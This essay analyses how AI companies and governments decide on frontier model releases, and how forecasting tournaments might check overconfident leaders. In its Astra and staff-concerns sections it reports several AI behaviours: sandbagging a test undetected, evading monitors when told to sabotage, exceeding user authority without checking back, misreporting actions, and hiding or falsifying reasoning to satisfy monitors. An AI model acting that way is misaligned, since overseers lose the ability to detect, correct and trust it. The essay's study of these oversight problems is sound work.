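The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports, reverse Sam Altman's decision to release a model and order a different course. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted terms under which the committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk limits. But the committee gets much of its information from the executives whose decisions it reviews, and their reports will probably omit any danger they have overlooked.

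OpenAI wrote a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with European and Californian law. It covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. In it, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, though the company decides what is acceptable. OpenAI also says it has treated models as past a danger threshold when it could not rule this out. This helps protect against overconfidence, because the people who want to release a model have to show that it is below the threshold.

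Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August because models were reaching levels that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the document. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks in the same month and gave its work to other groups. This could bring safety into more decisions, or it could leave nobody whose main job is to object.

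### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff reported to them on a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and the two then decided whether the company could go ahead. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but needed neither's approval for a release. Having two people decide is safer than having one, if either can say no. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, and he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, may well make the same mistakes because they left the same laboratory to found Anthropic together.

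Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 and dropped its promise to slow down on its own. The new version relies more on published risk reports, such as those METR reviewed. These reports give outsiders more to criticise, but they don't give anyone outside the company a veto.

Google DeepMind sets its own danger thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal council must accept the safety case before the company releases the model. The 2025 versions of the framework name several such councils but no single person who makes the final decision, and they give Alphabet's board no role in it. Councils make it harder for one overconfident person to decide alone, but also for outsiders to find out who was responsible for a mistake.

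| Company | Who reviews the tests | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 rules) | Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership picks | The chief executive or someone he names | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic (2025 rules) | Staff, with comments from inside and outside | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general powers over the company |
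| Google DeepMind (2025 rules) | Safety staff | Internal councils | The management of Google and Alphabet |

### The two Astra models

OpenAI's chain of approval was publicly tested in the summer of 2026. The company had stopped training new models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly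 slowed a model's development because of cyber risks.

The pause was narrower than a plain reading of the Preparedness Framework would suggest. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and no such standard existed when OpenAI wrote the framework. OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the missing standard, but then it would have decided what allowed it to continue when it already wanted to.

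On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models close to release, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic had said four days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. One or both companies might have been wrong, or both might have been right, since their models and safeguards differ. Outsiders could not tell, because only the companies had the full evidence.

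OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about four weeks after it began the pause. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers, including the US government, got the model's strongest hacking functions. In one test, the model refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It still did not refuse about one request in twelve, and a criminal can try more than once.

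OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the release, reported that monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But Astra was also harder to monitor. When researchers told it to do badly on a test on purpose, the monitors did not notice, and it could sometimes get past them when told to sabotage a task. This makes the lower flag rate somewhat less reassuring, because a model that is better at avoiding monitors would also get fewer flags. OpenAI points out that the evasion happened mostly when researchers asked for it, and that its other tests also found Astra better behaved than Sol. Either a cautious leader or an overconfident one could have approved the release on this evidence, so we can't tell from the approval which kind OpenAI had.

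On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. The model had done worse than its predecessor on a test of staying within its authority and a test of reporting what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

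OpenAI's decision to hold back the Astra update is limited evidence against the claim that AI companies' leaders dismiss bad news. Staff could see the problem by comparing two scores, whereas overconfidence does most damage when no test reveals the danger. The company could also keep selling the previous Astra, which probably made it cheaper to hold back an update than to hold back GPT-6 itself. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety group, Altman or the board committee stopped the release. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision before the company confirmed it.

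*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. The same people had approved a Critical model 25 days earlier, and no outsider had the authority to overrule them either time.

### What staff say about the executives

The most direct complaint that AI leaders underestimate danger comes from their own employees. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers described models that hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy monitors. Some thought these problems were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training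 new models.

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which is close to accusing them of overconfidence. Others feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. That is a different accusation, because a leader can know how dangerous a model is and still sell it.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply, as Mills reports them, addresses whether the executives understand the risks as well as their researchers do.

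Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The two dozen sources are also a small fraction of the thousands who work at the two companies. The executives have made alarming statements themselves, and Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Still, researchers who work with the models every day may notice trouble before it appears in a report to the chief executive.

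Leaders are also less likely to hear warnings if the people who would raise them have left. Axios listed several people who recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say they fear the dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

A rule about releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in included an unreleased model. If companies stop releasing their best models, chief executives will make more of their riskiest decisions before governments usually get involved.

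### The US government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. It works in these steps:

1. National security agencies build a secret test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
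3. The government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access to a covered model.
4. The developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids, who can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses.

Taking part is voluntary. A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences or permits for AI models. If the government's testers found something alarming on day 29, they could try to persuade the company, but the order would not let them block the release.

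The test also covers only hacking. It would not pick up the deceptive behaviour for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It also objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that government-funded research centres that take no money from AI companies should assess the standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. The proposal would take time and money, but it would help if the director were overconfident. Friedman found that national security officials are usually overconfident when they answer quick survey questions, though a director with a scored test and technical staff should do better.

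Most of the government's other expertise is in the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

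ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, adds that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. The centre had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

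Critics worry that the White House could change or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either could happen, but ending publication is a loss in both cases. If an official finds a serious flaw and the confident politician they report to dismisses it, nobody else will learn of the disagreement.

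The government has some power as a customer. On the day OpenAI released Astra, the Pentagon confirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Such a ban costs the company sales but does not stop it from supplying anyone else. In July members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls* on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The requirement would make a mistaken release easier to undo but would not give officials a say beforehand.

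### Britain, the European Union and China

The British AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release by agreement with the companies. In late 2024, for example, it worked with its American counterpart, now called CAISI, to test versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute has more money and steadier leadership than CAISI, but neither can block a release.

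The EU does not require approval before a release, but it has stronger powers afterwards. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. These powers work well for a model that runs on its maker's own computers, but they would do much less about one whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, because copies stay in circulation.

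China comes closer to requiring approval. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them with the authorities, who check, among other things, for politically unacceptable answers. These rules apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba, and were written mainly to regulate the content of answers.

### The unilateralist's curse

None of the American companies' rules require a firm to get a rival's consent before releasing a model. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem with such situations, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people could each take some action alone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Some will overestimate the action's value and others will underestimate it. The person with the highest estimate will tend to be the one who acts, so the action may happen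 even if almost everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize.

In an example with invented numbers, five firms have each built a similar model whose release would be harmful, with a value of −1 to the world. Each firm estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. A firm therefore releases the model only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one firm releases the model is 58%.

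Now suppose that people who overrate their own safety work are more likely to become leaders, so that every firm's estimate is 0.5 too high. The table compares the two cases and shows what happens if a release needs the support of at least three of the five firms.

| Firms' errors | One firm decides alone | Any of five can release | Majority of five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased and independent | 16% | 58% | 3% |
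| Biased by 0.5 and independent | 31% | 84% | 17% |
| Unbiased, with a correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 11% |
| Unbiased and identical | 16% | 16% | 16% |

In this example, the number of firms matters more than the overconfidence of their leaders. Five unbiased firms that decide separately create a higher risk (58%) than one biased firm that decides alone (31%). Replacing every overconfident chief executive with a well-calibrated one would cut the risk from 84% to 58%, but requiring a majority vote would cut it to 17% without replacing anyone. The vote can't remove the risk entirely, because all five firms share the bias.

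A regulator with a veto would also help. Suppose it has the same typical error as the firms but no bias, and judges once whether models of this kind are safe enough. A harmful model would then get past both the regulator and at least one of the five biased firms 13% of the time (0.16 × 0.84). But the regulator would also block 16% of good releases, those with a value of +1. A majority of unbiased firms would block only 3% of them, but competing firms have reasons to vote on grounds other than the public good.

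A board committee with a veto does the same job inside one company. If it judged independently and without bias, it would reduce the risk posed by one biased firm from 31% to 5%. OpenAI's committee may reduce it by much less, because it sees the same test results as the chief executive and hears about them from his staff.

### What firms can learn from each other's caution

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should give some weight to what the others think before acting alone. People could do this by discussing the decision, following a vote, or considering why nobody else has acted.

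To see how much that last question can matter, suppose half of all such models are harmful (−1) and half are beneficial (+1). A firm estimates its own model at +1, so it should think the release is 88% likely to be good. It then learns that four rivals with similar models have each decided against releasing. Four unbiased firms would all decline to release a harmful model 50% of the time, but a beneficial one only 0.06% of the time. The chance that the release is good therefore falls to less than 1%.

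An overprecise leader would go ahead anyway, because she believes her estimate is much more reliable than her rivals'. Overprecision makes the curse worse even if her estimate is unbiased. Real firms should change their minds less than in this calculation, because a rival may be holding back only until its model is ready, and companies seldom announce that they have decided against a release. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra was useful to other developers for this reason.

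Firms' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because firms use many of the same tests and training methods, and researchers move between them. When AI began to speed up AI research in 2026, METR's team and other outside experts both underestimated the speedup. The last two rows of the table show that shared errors weaken the curse, since the firms are less likely to disagree, but also weaken the protection of a vote. If all five firms rely on the same faulty test, asking all five is no better than asking one.

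Lone actors can be right despite the curse. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. That August two graduate students published a copy of about the same size, and in November OpenAI released the full version, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The least worried people had effectively decided for everyone, as the theory predicts, but they seem to have been right. Requiring unanimity would also block many beneficial releases. In the example above, five unbiased firms would all agree to a beneficial release only 42% of the time.

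### Racing

The unilateralist's curse assumes that the firms want the same thing and differ only in their judgement. AI companies also want to beat each other, which can make them take too much risk even if their judgement is perfect. In a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how much effort to put into safety, and more effort slows it down. The less effort the winner has put into safety, the more likely a disaster is.

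In this model of a race between AI teams, the danger grows if the teams strongly dislike the thought of a rival winning, and usually also if there are more teams. It can also grow if the teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is just behind can cut exactly enough safety work to overtake. The danger shrinks if skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

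A smaller example, again with invented numbers, shows what overconfidence adds. Two companies each have a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a month of testing would reduce this to 1%. If either company causes a disaster, both lose 100. If only one company tests, the other gets to market first and gains 10, while the slower company loses 10. The table shows a company's expected gain or loss.

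| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | −2 | −16 |
| **Company skips testing** | +4 | −10 |

Each company does better by skipping testing, whatever its rival does, so both skip and each loses 10. If both tested, each would lose only 2. This happens even though neither leader is overconfident. To reach the better outcome, they need an agreement that both can trust.

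Overconfidence makes it harder for companies to agree to delay release for joint testing. A well-calibrated leader expects joint testing to save her company 8, since it makes both models safer. A leader who wrongly believes that his own model is already at 1% expects it to save only 4, all from the rival's model. If the month's delay would also cost each company 6 in lost sales, she would sign the agreement and he would refuse.

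OpenAI's rules say it may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, on the argument that the danger already exists. It must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more careful than the rival. These conditions guard against a race to lower safeguards, but the least careful company can still lead others to weaken theirs. An overconfident leader would also be prone to underestimate the risk that lower safeguards add.

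In 2026 the companies moved some way towards a common position when, according to Axios, all the frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios describes "pacing" as a blander word for slowing down. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to, and that pacing does not mean a fixed delay.

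If each company judges for itself whether its safeguards are enough, the one with the most favourable view of its own will still move first. A public letter can make going ahead too soon embarrassing and may show each company that its rivals are worried too, but it does not by itself let one signatory stop another. In September Trump similarly called on the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would check that they were doing it.

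Competition law makes rivals wary of agreeing on when to sell their products, so a binding agreement would probably need a government's support. It would also need a way to check each company's claims. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of the companies' pauses would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify, inside a company, that a model is aligned.

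## Forecasting tournaments as a check on confident leaders

The companies' release rules specify who decides, but not how to tell whose judgement of danger is reliable. A forecasting tournament is one way to find out. People give probabilities for events that anyone can check later, and the organisers score them on accuracy. This could restrain an overconfident leader by giving the people around him a second estimate and, over time, by showing whose judgement deserves attention, including his own if he takes part.

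### How a tournament works

The organisers start by writing a question that will have a clear answer. "Will the new model be dangerous?" is too vague. A better version might be "Will the company announce before 1 July that someone used the model to break into another firm's network?" A common test is whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what it meant.

Participants then give a probability, which they can change as often as they like until the question closes. In the best-known tournament, every day's forecast counted towards the score. Suppose an event happens on day 90. A forecaster who says 50% for the first 30 days and 90% for the other 60 gets an average Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). One who makes the same change a month later gets 0.17. So anyone who sticks to an outdated forecast because backing down looks weak gets a worse score for each day they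 delay.

Raw scores are unfair if people choose their own questions, because some questions are easier than others. Organisers therefore often compare each person with everyone else who answered the same questions. If Ana scored 0.05 on questions where the crowd scored 0.04, and Ben scored 0.20 where the crowd scored 0.28, Ben ranks higher.

The last step is to combine the forecasts. A plain average beats most individuals, and giving more weight to people with good records usually improves it. Many organisers then "extremise" the result, which Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes as shifting it towards 0% or 100%. They do this because an average is too cautious when forecasters hold different evidence. Suppose three people start at 50%, each finds a different piece of evidence, and each moves to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces would be about 93% sure.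 If all three had read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right. The more the forecasters' information overlaps, the less extremising is justified, and it overlaps a lot in a committee whose members have all read the same safety report.

A prediction market combines opinions through trading. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 60 cents, the price implies about a 60% chance of the event. But traders can profit from good timing without knowing much about the event. This is one reason *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) advises governments to ask people for probabilities directly.

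Leaderboards can reward risk-takers, as promotion contests do. Suppose five events each have a 70% chance of happening. An honest forecaster says 70% every time, and a gambler says 100%. The gambler gets the better score only if all five happen, which is 17% of the time. But if many gamblers enter and bet on different combinations of outcomes, one of them will probably come first. Long contests are much safer guides to skill than short ones, because with 50 such events, a gambler who says 100% every time beats the honest forecaster less than 1% of the time.

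### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams recruited forecasters and submitted a combined probability for each question every day. The questions covered topics such as elections, wars and currencies. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. According to Tetlock, IARPA asked nearly 500 questions over the four years, and more than 20,000 volunteers made over a million forecasts for the project.

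IARPA compared the teams' forecasts with the simple average of a control group's forecasts. Tetlock reports that Good Judgment beat that average by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* credits the win to training, teams and markets, groups of top forecasters, and better algorithms for combining forecasts.

Good Judgment also ran experiments inside the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* describes how the team assigned volunteers at random to different conditions, which allowed it to test three ideas:

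- Training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, and to average several estimates. It took less than an hour. Over the four years, trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained ones.
- Teaming let people share information and argue about their reasons. Tetlock writes that after the first year, teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone.
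- Tracking put the best 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, into elite teams of about a dozen.

Tracking is the closest thing in this research to promoting people for calibration. The first year's best forecasters pulled further ahead in the second year, whereas they would have fallen back to the average if they had only been lucky. Still, roughly 30% of them dropped out of the top 2% each year. Selection was not the only cause of their improvement, because the elite teams also gave them able colleagues and a title to live up to. An organisation that promoted its best forecasters would change their surroundings too, so the experiment is a fair guide to what promotion might do for accuracy. It did not test whether good forecasters would be good at running anything.

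### Did the volunteers beat the spies?

Good Judgment did 25% to 30% better than the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where officials with top-secret clearance traded on world events. This comparison is the source of the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, although the analysts could read secret information.

According to a wiki entry on the *Good Judgment Project*, the winning forecasts came from the project's best algorithm, while the officials' came from the price on a market where few people traded. When Good Judgment's own volunteers traded on a market, they did about as well as the officials. Much of the 30% therefore seems to come from the method of combining forecasts rather than from the people making them.

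The agencies' considered judgement appears in their written reports, not in a market for volunteers. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared the reports with the market and found the market more accurate. Most reports don't give numbers, so five analysts who had not worked on them read the reports and estimated the probabilities that the writers had in mind. Mandel (2019) disputed the conclusion in *Too soon to tell*. The method makes it hard to tell whether an error came from the writer or the reader. If a well-calibrated writer means 80% and the reader guesses 60%, the report's Brier score gets worse by 0.04 on average, though the writer made no mistake. The five analysts had also made their own forecasts on the same questions before reading the reports, which may have influenced their estimates.

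The safest conclusion is that members of the public using good methods, without access to secret information, forecast at least about as well as officials with access. Even that should worry anyone who defends a decision by saying that outsiders haven't seen the evidence.

### What the agencies did with it

The officials' market ran from 2010 to 2020 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, who traded in points rather than money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one insider's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence assessments ever cited the market. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took charge of the market for a while and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished product was outside the agency's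 research mission, and the funding ran out.

Good Judgment's methods fared little better inside the agencies. The agencies circulated its training course among analysts, but none of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include Good Judgment's forecasts in a finished report.

The researchers asked the interviewees what had gone wrong and sorted the answers, some of which fitted more than one heading.

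| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, or no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| People didn't trust a method they couldn't follow | 8% |

One interviewee said that the market threatened the hierarchy because it gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's. Another suspected that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. If they were right, people who rose without being scored have the most to lose from scoring, and they also decide whether to keep it. But both interviewees were guessing at other people's motives. Samotin and colleagues found their interviewees largely through earlier forecasting projects, so many of them probably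 liked the idea of forecasting markets and were inclined to blame their failure on bureaucracy.

Some officials had a better reason for indifference. One interviewee said that most big foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This is sometimes true. If a company would release a model at any risk below 5%, a tournament that moves its estimate from 1% to 3% shouldn't change its decision, but one that moves it from 3% to 10% should. Organisers who don't ask where a decision-maker's threshold lies can easily produce accurate forecasts that don't affect any decision.

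Ciocca and colleagues list 14 American forecasting programmes that began between 1994 and 2021. By 2022, eleven had closed and the officials' market had lost its funding. Of the two still running, INFER has since closed, and the other was a CIA-funded group that relies mostly on statistical models of political instability. Many of the programmes that closed were research projects with a planned end, so closure alone doesn't mean they failed, but the list includes no case in which the research became routine practice.

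INFER began at Georgetown University as a platform called Foretell, moved to the University of Maryland, and ended as the RAND Forecasting Initiative at RAND, a large policy research organisation. Its questions covered geopolitics and technology, including AI. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts. They wrote reasons for about nine in ten of them, which addressed a common complaint that the officials' market produced only numbers. The forecasts informed RAND's own research. RAND's archive does not include a reason for the closure, but it keeps the leaderboards, so the best forecasters can still show employers their rankings.

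The British government's forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to estimate the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, or how far covid rates would fall. In the platform's first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries took part, and by November 2021 it had collected 19,000 forecasts. The platform ranks people by accuracy but gives them no reward, and they can take part anonymously.

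Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States. Their evidence covers how many officials joined but does not show what ministers did with the results. Anonymity lets a junior official safely contradict a minister's favourite theory, but a good score can't help her career unless she reveals her identity.

A smaller contest in Britain suggests that such a platform could find good forecasters at different levels of seniority. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began inside the British government, asked officials and its own staff to predict whether policies would be delivered successfully. The five best forecasters included a senior civil servant and BIT's human resources coordinator. The contest was short, so some of the winners will just have been lucky, and the result is weak evidence that rank and accuracy are unrelated.

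### Google's internal markets

Companies can run tournaments more easily than governments can, since one person can order one. Google opened a prediction market for its staff in 2005 and another in April 2020. The second drew more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees in about a year and a half.

In a 2015 paper, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets' squared errors were up to 25% smaller than those of the firms' own experts. This is good evidence that a company can get better forecasts from a market among its staff than from its expert forecasters.

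Google's market was also too optimistic about Google. In an earlier paper, the same researchers and Justin Wolfers found that the bias was stronger among new employees and on days when the share price had risen. The bias shrank over time because experienced traders and those with good records bet against it. An AI company that opened a market on its own safety should expect the same bias at first, and should be especially careful if it is hiring fast and its shares are rising.

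Documented cases of these forecasts changing a senior person's decision are hard to find. One of the American interviewees advised supporters to collect a few such cases, and thought they would persuade officials more than any study of accuracy would. I know of no official or executive who was promoted because of a forecasting score.

### Forecasts for AI companies

AI companies have made only loose use of forecasts in their safety work. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's safety policy called for informal forecasts of how much further training might improve a model's results on dangerous tasks before the next round of tests. Such forecasts are sensible because a model that falls just short of a threshold today may pass it next month, but the policy did not require anyone to score them. OpenAI considered forecasters' views before it released GPT-4 in 2023 but kept to its own launch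 schedule.

Outside the companies, the Forecasting Research Institute's panels regularly forecast AI progress, and one of its studies came close to providing what a company needs to decide whether to release a model. In 2025 it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled forecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on the models and on orders of synthetic DNA. An executive could use those estimates to decide how much a safeguard is worth.

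Most of the experts thought that AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but tests that year suggested that OpenAI's o3 model already had. Superforecasters have been no better at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they and the general public were furthest off, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. A board that had used superforecasters' predictions about capability instead of its chief executive's would therefore have been further off.

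Forecasts also have to reach decision-makers. In February 2026 the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave competitors its forecasts for five AI scenarios and asked them to turn these into short policy papers. Its *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a hypothetical reader who has 15 minutes for a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The competition responds to the American officials who found probabilities interesting but not useful.

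### AI systems as forecasters

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that until recently, getting a second opinion from superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. AI systems can now do the work in minutes and are about as accurate as skilled people on ordinary questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run a series of contests between AI bots and ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives each season's score for a team of the ten best bots against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

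| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to tell from chance. The four best individual forecasters were still people. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the ten best bots. Choosing forecasters by their record mattered more than having many of them, as in the IARPA tournament.

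In July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate, and it planned to collect new ones. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). On 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, including first.

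Good Judgment, now a company that sells human forecasts, disagrees. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the questions settled so far were mostly short-term ones with plenty of data, and that the test leaves out teamwork, updating forecasts and writing good questions. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but it is right about question-writing. An AI forecaster gives a probability for whatever its user asks, and an overconfident leader may ask about the wrong danger.

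On many ForecastBench questions, forecasters could see the current price on a prediction market, which may explain some of their accuracy. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the site did worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. There is no market price for a question like "Will our unreleased model deceive its users?", so nobody knows how good AI forecasters are at the questions that a release depends on.

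Even so, a cheap AI forecaster lets a junior researcher, a trustee or a regulator challenge a leader with a reasoned probability, without asking anyone for a budget. The danger is that everyone consults the same system. Google DeepMind and xAI make some of the best forecasters and also release frontier models, so a company might use its own forecaster to judge whether its next model is safe, and share the forecaster's blind spots.

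### What scores can't settle

Scoring works worst for rare disasters, because a few quiet years fit a low estimate of the risk almost as well as a high one. If the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic is 1.5%, someone who always forecasts zero would get an average Brier score of 0.0150 over many years (lower is better, and 0 is perfect), and someone who correctly forecasts 1.5% would get 0.0148. A leader who denies the danger altogether would therefore score almost perfectly. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, but only after the disaster has happened.

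Organisers can instead ask about more common warning signs, such as whether testers will find a way past a safeguard within three months. These questions settle quickly, but using them to check a leader's view of the larger risk assumes that someone who keeps getting them wrong has probably misjudged that risk too. In the institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI was.

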